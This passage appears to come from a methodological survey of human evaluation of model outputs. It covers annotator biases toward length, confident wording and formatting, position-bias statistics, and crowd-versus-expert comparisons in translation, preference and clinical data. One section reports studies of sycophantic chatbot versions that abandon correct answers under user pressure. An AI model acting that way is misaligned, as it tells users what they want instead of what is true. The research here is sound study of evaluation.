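Researchers can influence the result when they remove workers after collecting the data. In the story experiments, the 40-second limit changed one average by 0.41 points, almost as much as the gap in coherence between GPT-2 and the human writers in side-by-side ratings. A researcher who tried several limits could choose the one that favoured a particular model.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared two metrics with the judgements of 46 graduates, three per item. To keep exclusions from favouring either metric, a separate team handled recruitment and quality control. That team could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the metrics, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with the other annotators. It excluded one person. Restoring this person's 14 judgements changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Reporting the result both ways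 takes little extra work and lets readers see whether the exclusions mattered.

Most published evaluations do not allow such a check. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long model outputs. Only 6% described filtering the data, for instance with attention checks, and 22% described a procedure for ensuring quality. The most common number of annotators was still three, and no paper justified its sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a given effect. Reporting has improved only a little since the 2021 survey, as far as the two can be compared. The share of papers that do not give the number of annotators fell from 31% to 23%.

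Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave information about annotator training for only 18.7% of the tasks. Researchers who evaluated models reported less about recruitment, training and quality control than researchers who built datasets, and the gap persisted throughout the period. Some of those evaluating models surely used controls they didn't report, but a reader who sees only an average score cannot know whether the workers read the outputs.

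## Experiments with planted errors and reversed order

A gold question shows whether a worker knows a particular answer. Researchers can learn more by making two versions of an output that differ in one feature, such as a factual error, and checking whether annotators respond to the difference.

This gets around a limit of the scoring equation, in which an item's quality $q_i$ and the error $s_i$ that everyone shares on it always appear as one sum. If random errors average out, the mean score of the flawed version differs from that of the original by

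$$\Delta q + \Delta s$$

The planted error makes the output worse, so the experimenter knows that $\Delta q$ is negative. If the mean score hardly moves, $\Delta s$ must be positive, which means the annotators share a bias in favour of the flawed version. Reversing the order of two outputs is even simpler to interpret. It doesn't change their quality, so any systematic change in the choices is bias.

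### Which flaws annotators punish

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of each answer, and the researchers edited any that lacked the intended flaws. Six versions had about 100 words: a correct one, three with factual errors of increasing seriousness, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six repeated these features in about 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

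Pairing every version with every other in both orders gave 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made an average of 14 judgements each, so each comparison got about one judgement. All the workers were in the US and had completed over 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. They picked the better answer or called a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts, who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the topics, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

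The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A version with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ in a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The table shows how many points each flaw cost, compared with the correct 100-word answer:

| Flaw | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 |
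| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 |
| Bad grammar | 76 | 54 | 711 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 |

The crowd marked down short answers most and treated major factual errors about as severely as bad grammar. It rated the correct answer 66 points above the one with major errors, which means the correct answer would win only 59% of the time, compared with 83% among the experts. The crowd even rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one (1025 against 970), while the experts clearly preferred the correct one. GPT-4 marked down every flaw more than people did, and bad grammar most of all.

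Each version appeared in 880 of the crowd's comparisons but only about 33 of the experts', so the experts' smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. Wu and Aji also point out that level of detail was one of the criteria, which gave judges a reason to prefer longer answers.

To test whether the workers had noticed the errors but cared more about detail, Wu and Aji ran the comparisons again with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Most of the crowd apparently did not check the facts. On accuracy alone, the crowd's ratings were 963 for the short correct answers and 955 for the short answers with major errors, while the experts' ratings were 1040 and 787.

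### Confident wording hides errors

Annotators may also miss errors because of how an output sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models were given hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. One group of Prolific workers scored overall quality and another marked specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third group rated how assertive the outputs sounded, and these ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked.

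The researchers checked about 60 outputs in each style themselves. Leaving out outputs in which the model refused to answer, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

| Style | Marked by the crowd | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, since the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two outputs, and they don't claim their own labels are unbiased. But the main conclusion, that the assertive tone made workers more trusting, requires only the weak assumption that the assertive outputs contained at least a third as many errors as the cautious ones.

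The usual quality checks did not reveal this problem. Earlier in the study, the workers' agreement on factual errors, measured by Gwet's AC1 coefficient, was 0.64, which the researchers considered good. As an attention check, the researchers had also paired some outputs with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. However, they also marked these answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. Their bad overall impression of an answer seems to have affected how they answered unrelated questions about it.

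### Padding, formatting and length

Wu and Aji's short answers contained less information than the long ones, so their experiment cannot show whether people like length for its own sake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate such features by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it. They made 100 pairs per feature, and three Prolific workers judged each pair. The majority labels were as follows:

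- Workers preferred the padded version only 33.7% of the time.
- They preferred the version with technical jargon 20.9% of the time.
- They were about evenly split on flattery.
- They liked lists and other structure about as much as reward models did, and those models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time.

In existing preference data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. This correlation is weaker evidence of bias than an experimental result, because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with other qualities that annotators may like, such as expertise. However, the workers in the experiment had to justify every choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per feature, so they may have been more careful than most annotators.

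Length had a much larger effect in an experiment with practising lawyers. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality. The better output in a pair was nearly always longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker output, aiming to make it longer than the better one by as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these new comparisons. Their preference for the better output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

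Yang and colleagues split the result into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two percentages gives $L$ = 13.3 points, and their average minus 50 gives $Q$ = 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the better output's original advantage was therefore associated with its length. The 95% confidence interval for $L$ is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

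Yang and colleagues do not call all of this bias, because the new version of the weaker output may have contained more useful legal analysis as well as more words. This could also explain why the lawyers' result differs from that of Bharadwaj and colleagues. People may dislike obvious padding but reward length when it looks like thoroughness, which is harder to check.

### Flattery

Flattery seems to work better on the person who receives it. Participants in two experiments from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a flattering AI's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering one.

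Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people on Prolific to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In separate tests, a simulated user kept pushing each version towards wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.52 points for trust. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users a great deal.

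The accurate version differed in both tone and willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain could not separate their effects. In *Mind the Style* (2026), a friendly chatbot and a direct one got similar helpfulness ratings, which is weak evidence that disagreement matters more than tone.

The workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study read flattery addressed to someone else, which may be why it did not sway them. If so, crowd workers who judge other people's conversations will underestimate how much flattery appeals to users, and a requester should not treat the workers' indifference as evidence that flattery is harmless.

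### Testing one worker for position bias

Evidence on whether people favour the first option is mixed. Wu and Aji say in their introduction that their crowd annotators were almost unbiased about order, but in their analysis they report a notable preference for the first answer. Their experts leaned towards the second. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the first model won 49.94% of 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare replies from two anonymous models. Longer lists seem to produce more bias. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random.

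Even if workers choose the first output about 50% of the time on average, some may lean towards the first output and others towards the second. To test one worker, a requester can count how often the worker chose the first output, ignoring ties. If the order of each pair was random, an unbiased worker has a 50% chance of choosing the first output each time, whatever their tastes, because their favourite is equally likely to be in either place.

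If the options aren't in random order, correct answers can look like bias toward a position. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people chose the first of four options 38.2% of the time on one set of questions, where it was always correct, and 20.9% of the time on others. People who knew the answers would have chosen it more often in that set even without bias.

With 14 comparisons, the probability that an unbiased worker chooses the first output at least 12 times is

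$$\frac{91 + 14 + 1}{2^{14}} = \frac{106}{16{,}384} \approx 0.65\%$$

Doubling this probability to also cover workers who favour the second output gives 1.3%, below the usual 5% threshold. The figure for 11 choices of the same side is 5.7%, so the test flags a worker only if she chooses one side at least 12 times.

This makes the test very weak. Suppose a worker is undecided on 40% of pairs and then always picks the first output. She will choose it 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, yet 14 comparisons will expose her only 16% of the time. The table shows how the chance of detection grows:

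| Comparisons per worker | Same-side choices needed | Worker who picks the first 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 4% | 16% | 45% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% | 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Testing many workers also creates false alarms. If all 377 of Wu and Aji's workers had been unbiased and had made 14 choices each, the test would still have flagged about five of them. If 38 of them had instead picked the first output 80% of the time and the rest had been unbiased, the test would have flagged about 17 of the 38 and about four of the unbiased workers.

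The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 377 workers, the threshold becomes 0.013%, so only someone who chose the same side all 14 times would be flagged. A worker with a 70% lean has less than a 1% chance of doing that. The requester would need about 130 comparisons from her to have an 80% chance of catching her. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged workers, but it cannot make up for a lack of data.

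Detecting one person's bias therefore takes many items per annotator and, for most biases, several annotators per item. Position bias is an exception because, when the order of replies is random, an unbiased annotator should choose the first one about half the time. An annotator who usually chooses the longer reply may prefer length, or may have received pairs in which the longer reply was better. Other annotators' choices on the same pairs help to distinguish these explanations.

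Researchers who want a broad sample often limit how many judgements each person makes. Wu and Aji allowed at most 20 per worker, too few to reveal an individual's bias. If 53 workers had made the same 5,280 judgements, each would have made about 100, enough to identify nearly everyone with a 70% lean before any correction for multiple tests.

*FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, avoided showing human annotators the same pair twice in opposite orders because they might remember their first judgement. Showing new pairs in random order avoids this problem.

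### What reversing the order leaves behind

Most evaluations deal with position bias by showing each pair in both orders, or in random order, which is called counterbalancing. If $B$ is the advantage of coming first, Yang and colleagues' model can include it:

$$p_{\text{A first}} = 0.5 + Q + L + B, \qquad p_{\text{A second}} = 0.5 + Q + L - B$$

The average of the two is $0.5 + Q + L$. Averaging removes the order effect but not the preference for length, because the longer output is longer in both positions. The same applies to confident wording and any other trait of the output. Adding annotators would not remove a preference they share either, so the experimenter has to change the trait itself, as Yang and colleagues did with length.

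Counterbalancing does not always remove the order effect completely. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives an example with a language model as the judge, and the arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose a judge picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining 20% prefers one kind of text nine times out of ten. Counterbalancing gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, so a strong preference looks weak. The better option still wins on average, but by much less than the difference in quality warrants.

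### Is a preference for style a bias?

A requester might object that style is part of what users want. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and a polite reply is more pleasant than a rude one. If the workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred structured answers to unstructured ones with the same content, they may have been right to do so.

Ordinary votes cannot show whether formatting biases voters. On Compar:IA, replies with more bold text won more often, even after Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length, vocabulary and the model that wrote the reply. Adjusting the ranking for all these features of presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The researchers suggest that formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or that better models may format their answers more clearly. Removing only bias should have made the ranking match tests of ability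 more closely, but adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks they checked. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

Whether a preference counts as bias depends on what the requester asked. Naveed and Fain asked people how respectful a chatbot was, so a low score for one that kept disagreeing was a legitimate answer. Hosking and colleagues asked whether an output contained factual errors, which does not depend on how confident it sounds. The objection therefore has some force for questions about overall preference, but not when workers miss errors because the text sounds confident.

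Asking about accuracy separately makes the bias easier to recognise, though it may not reduce it. When Wu and Aji added a separate accuracy question, their crowd still rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short correct ones. A requester who needs to know whether outputs are true needs annotators who are able and willing to check them.

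## Comparisons between crowd workers and experts

People who can check whether a medical or legal answer is right are scarce and charge more than crowd workers, so requesters want to know when a crowd can replace them. That depends a lot on what an annotator needs to know to answer the question. Anyone who reads two replies can tell which one covers more of the topic, but an annotator can't tell whether a reply recommends a safe dose of painkiller without knowing the dose or looking it up. The experiments with planted errors suggest that most crowd workers don't look things up.

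### Agreement without knowledge

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies about painkillers recommend a dangerous dose. Five pharmacists check one reply independently. Each of them would pass 95% of the safe replies and 20% of the dangerous ones. If all five pass this reply, their votes multiply the odds that it is dangerous by

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.95}\right)^5 \approx 0.0004$$

and the probability falls from 10% to about 0.005%.

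Five crowd workers who do not know the safe dose might also pass 95% of the safe replies, but they would pass the same share of the dangerous ones, so their unanimous vote multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 10%.

An agreement coefficient may not reveal the problem, because annotators who lack the relevant knowledge may all rely on the same cue, such as how confident a reply sounds. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the screened summary annotators agreed with one another much more than with the experts.

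### Professional translators and the crowd

In 2020, crowd workers scored the Chinese-to-English entries in the Conference on Machine Translation's (WMT) yearly competition. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators judge many of the same translations. The translators judged ten sets of translations from Chinese to English and ten from English to German, and both groups included human translations.

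The professionals used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Instead of giving an overall score, they highlighted every error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence), and gave each one a category and a severity. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, added 5 points to the segment's score. A minor error added 1 point, or 0.1 for punctuation. A perfect segment would score 0, while one with a major mistranslation, a slightly awkward phrase and a wrong quotation mark would score 6.1.

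Separate groups of crowd workers and professionals also scored the translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6, which helps to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of marking errors. The table shows five of the ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, with their ranks among all ten:

| Translations | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
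| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

Both groups of professionals ranked the human translations first. The crowd workers identified the worst system but hardly distinguished the rest, with eight of their ten average scores between 4.99 and 5.11. In WMT's original results, Human B ranked last of nine. Those results are harder to compare with the professionals' ratings, because WMT's crowd workers checked each translation against an English reference instead of the Chinese text.

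Non-experts may share the mistake of underrating free translations. Linguists produced one set of English-to-German translations by paraphrasing existing ones as freely as they could without changing the meaning. The professionals ranked this set third, above every machine translation. The crowd ranked it fifth, and WMT's own annotators, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the idea that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A free translation uses words an annotator doesn't expect, and it takes some skill to see that they mean the same thing.

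The professionals also had individual biases. On the Chinese-to-English translations, the most lenient of the six gave an average error score of 3.50 and the most severe gave 6.27, although all six rated similar amounts of output from every system. For English to German, one of the six often used the category for awkward style and another almost never did. These differences had little effect on the ranking because anyone who judged a document judged all ten of its translations.

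Experts also need to give many ratings to rank systems reliably. Freitag and colleagues estimated that each system needed 951 professional ratings for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to reach an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the ranking from the full results. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), the studies that supported using crowd workers to evaluate machine translation used older systems, and their findings may not hold for better ones. A likely reason is that almost anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but it takes a translator to notice when a fluent sentence has a subtly wrong meaning.

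### Translation evaluation since then

Translation systems have improved greatly. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs in the 2025 competition. Most of that evaluation used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method in which the annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) notes that ESA's designers say non-experts can use it too.

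WMT nevertheless relied mostly on professional translators and linguists in 2025. For six languages, including Ukrainian and Maasai, it used bilingual workers who had performed well on the crowd platform Toloka. Two annotators judged each segment, and everyone working on a language pair also completed the same control task, which let Kocmi and colleagues model each person's bias. They chose types of text, such as news and stories, so that annotators would need no specialist knowledge beyond the languages.

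For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had tested this with professional translators in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations side by side instead of one reduced the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17. Side-by-side presentation had also helped crowd workers distinguish GPT-2's stories from human ones, so it seems useful for both experts and non-experts.

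Language models are now another cheap alternative to experts, alongside crowd workers. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a language-model evaluator found translation errors as well as experts did, at about a twentieth of the cost.

### MultiPref and "Whose Gold?"

Translation is a specialised skill, so the results might not carry over to ordinary chatbot replies. The MultiPref dataset allows a more direct comparison. It contains 10,461 pairs of replies from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged each pair on a five-point preference scale. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the dataset to examine what would change if a requester hired one group instead of the other.

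Each pool had two annotators, so it had no majority label when they disagreed, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs (about 680). Usually one pool called a tie and the other chose a winner, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs (about 265) they chose opposite winners.

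These figures do not show that expertise caused the differences. With only two annotators from each pool, some reversals would occur even if both pools had the same tastes. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of crowd workers prefer the first reply, and nobody calls a tie. Both pairs of annotators will be unanimous 46% of the time, and in 11% of those cases they will choose opposite winners. Jha's study also found rates of disagreement similar to those on MultiPref in a comparison without crowd workers. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, it compared the benchmark's own authors with a group of recruited experts. On 246 unanimous cases, the two pools' labels differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

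#### How tie-breaking rules change the figures

To include all 10,461 pairs, a researcher needs a rule for pools that split. Jha tried four, and the results vary a lot:

| Rule when a pool splits | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out (both pools unanimous) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
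| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 2.5% and 9.2% in the first two rows both represent the same 265 or so pairs on which the pools chose opposite winners, first as a share of 10,461 pairs and then as a share of 2,885. If a split counts as a tie, the pools can choose opposite winners only when both are unanimous, so the larger total contains no additional reversals.

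The 29.8% comes largely from the rule. If both experts choose B and the two crowd workers split, the rule records the crowd's choice as A, which counts as a reversal even though one crowd worker agreed with the experts. The last rule changes the ranking because annotators chose B much more often than A in this dataset, and Jha regards that as an artefact. Anyone who sees only "experts and crowds disagree on 30% of items" should ask how the researchers handled ties.

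#### Why a longer ranking would probably change

In the first four rows, the experts and the crowd ranked the six models in the same order. Individual disagreements largely cancel when averaged over thousands of pairs, but not completely. Switching from experts to the crowd changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and two neighbours in the ranking swap places if that difference exceeds the gap between their win rates.

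If the changes follow a normal distribution, neighbours that are $d$ points apart swap with probability $p = \Phi(-d/2.6)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ranking of K models has K − 1 neighbouring pairs (K here counts models, not annotators). If the swaps are roughly independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^{K-1}$$

Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the range of win rates in the data. Six models would be 4 points apart, so each adjacent pair has about a 6% chance of swapping, and the ranking has a 28% chance of changing. Ten models would be 2.2 points apart, so each of the nine adjacent pairs has about a 20% chance of swapping, and the ranking has an 86% chance of changing. With twenty models, the ranking has a more than 99.9% chance of changing.

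Resampling the real comparisons also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time, and Jha treats this match as support for the longer rankings. The match may be partly a coincidence. For the real gaps between the models, which were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, the formula gives a probability of over 60%, mainly because one pair is so close. Either way, the identical rankings are partly due to luck.

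How much disagreement between crowd workers and experts matters depends on how the labels are used. A developer choosing between models will rarely care which of two nearly equal models ranks first. But someone training a reward model on the labels uses each pair separately, so errors in the labels don't cancel out.

#### Language-model judges and the crowd

Researchers often check a language-model judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, counting only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders:

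| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. The effect is fairly small, and it shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when the analysis includes the pairs on which a judge contradicted itself. The cause is unknown. Jha first suggested noise in the labels, then withdrew the idea because noise should have produced a larger effect for more consistent judges, and the effect was smaller for them. The judges may instead have learned from crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this.

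A language-model judge that agrees with human annotators in general may agree less with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare replies in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with language-model judges on 68% of overall preferences and the psychologists on 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Those judges are now obsolete, but the same check is worth repeating with newer ones.

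### Clinical answers

Requesters have the most reason to want experts in medicine, but medical experts can also disagree considerably. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, three per answer, on correctness, relevance and whether they told the patient about risks. Each physician judged 150 answers twice, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer.

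Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, depended on both the question and the method:

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Judging single sentences improved agreement on correctness, since a physician can check one claim at a time. It reduced agreement on relevance, because whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks was low with both methods, and combining the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer lowered it to 0.27. To judge whether an answer gives enough warnings, a physician has to think of the missing ones, and different physicians will think of different warnings.

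The 0.90 for correctness is weak evidence that the physicians agreed on which sentences were wrong, because Randolph's kappa, like the coefficient S, is high whenever nearly all labels are the same. Two physicians who each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct would reach about 0.91. In this study, the average correctness scores in the sentence-by-sentence design were between 0.93 and 0.99, so the physicians had few errors to agree or disagree about.

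The experts also seem to have shared a bias. When they judged whole answers, those by other physicians scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. Judged sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the annotators mistook length for quality, much as the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have done. But the scores could differ without such a bias. A short answer can contain only true sentences and still leave out something important, which an annotator who reads one sentence at a time is less likely to notice.

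#### Patients and physicians

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how laypeople and physicians judged the same medical answers. The researchers took 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' ratings differed between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably.

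The two groups answered different questions, however. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and possible harm, among other things. The laypeople rated how easy an answer was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it seemed. An answer can be clear and wrong, so both groups may have been right. Only the lay question about trust comes close to accuracy, and it still measures an impression. The study does show that favourable ratings from patients are poor evidence that doctors will find nothing to criticise. To measure the effect of expertise, the researchers would have had to ask both groups the same questions.

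Laypeople are the better judges of some of those questions. A physician knows what "take with food" implies for a particular drug and may not notice that the phrase would confuse a patient.

### Where crowds do well

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for crowds. It studies answers that summarise search results and cite their sources, like those AI search engines produce. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up documents before it answers.) The dataset, CrowdRAG-25, includes judgements on 65 topics with six answers each, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. Five workers from Prolific compared each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven qualities, giving 47,320 judgements.

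Agreement was low at first, with an average alpha of 0.19. The researchers then used MACE to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter:

| Which answer … | Alpha, all workers | Alpha, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 |
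| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Workers agreed most about detail and coverage, which readers can more or less see in the text, and least about style. Some of the improvement after removal is automatic, as it was with the Brexit posts, but the final figures are respectable for this kind of task. The order of the answers made almost no difference to agreement. When workers rated single answers instead of comparing two, alpha was only 0.21, even after the same correction.

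The price was low, at 6 cents per judgement or 30 cents for the combined label from five workers, according to Gienapp and colleagues. Their total spending of $3,673, which includes pilots, platform fees and tax, works out to 8 cents per judgement and 39 cents per combined label.

They also had three members of their own team judge 30 pairs on which the crowd had failed to reach a majority for most qualities. The team members hardly agreed with one another either (average alpha 0.03) and often called a tie, which the crowd workers tended to avoid. Those pairs probably had no clear winner, so using experts on them would have been a waste. Nobody checked the other 80% of pairs, where the crowd reached a majority but might have been wrong.

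Most importantly, the workers did not judge whether the answers were true. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and agreement with the sources because both require closely comparing the answer with the documents it cites. The question of which answer "better answers the query" is about relevance. Their results therefore support using a crowd for qualities that a reader can judge from the text, but they do not resolve the painkiller problem.

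### Dividing the work

The simplest way to divide the work is by question. A requester can ask crowd workers which reply is clearer or covers more, and ask experts only whether it is correct. Experts can also rate only some of an answer's sentences. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings of three sentences per answer correlated at above 0.8 with ratings of six, and took about as long as judging the whole answer once. At the $25 an hour they paid, a physician's four minutes on one answer cost about $1.66. Three physicians would cost about $5 per answer, compared with the 30 cents for five crowd workers' combined label on one question.

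A requester can also send only some outputs to an expert. On MultiPref, Jha found that experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close, so sending the expert only comparisons between similarly strong models would not have helped.

Disagreement among crowd workers is a better signal than the majority vote if at least a few workers have the relevant knowledge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies recommend a dangerous dose. One worker in five recognises a dangerous dose and always flags it. Otherwise, workers flag 5% of replies at random. With five workers per reply, a majority would flag only about nine of the 100 dangerous replies, but at least one worker would flag about 75 of them, along with about 200 of the 900 safe ones. A pharmacist who read these 280 or so replies, instead of all 1,000, would find about three-quarters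 of the dangerous ones.

If no worker knows the dose, the same procedure finds about 23 of the 100 dangerous replies, which is no better than choosing replies at random. To find out which case applies, requesters need an expert to check some of the replies that the crowd passed unanimously. In the first case, about 720 such replies would include 25 dangerous ones, and a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one. In the second, about one in ten would be dangerous, so the sample would contain about ten.

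Having experts label a random sample of replies can also correct the crowd's average. Suppose the crowd passes 92% of replies. In a random sample of 100, the experts reject 13 that the crowd passed and pass one that it rejected. The crowd's pass rate is then about 12 points too high, so the corrected rate is 80%. Its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 4 points using the experts' 100 verdicts alone. The crowd's labels add little here because they predict the experts' verdicts poorly. They would add more on a question where the two groups agree more closely.

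Experts can also revise somebody else's annotations. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, the quality of ratings improved when experts revised an earlier set of error marks, whether the marks came from a person or a program. The first round did not use crowd workers, so it is unclear how well this would work with them. An expert who starts from a crowd's marks might also overlook errors that the crowd missed.

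Comparing crowd workers with a single expert works poorly on questions like risk disclosure, where physicians disagree with one another. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes an affordable compromise. Many physicians judged a core set of answers, and the researchers then added a smaller number of ratings for the others. This settled most of the correctness labels without relying on any one physician. The physicians agreed less about the questions' difficulty, and the researchers treat those labels as opinions.

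## Analysis of datasets with many annotators per item

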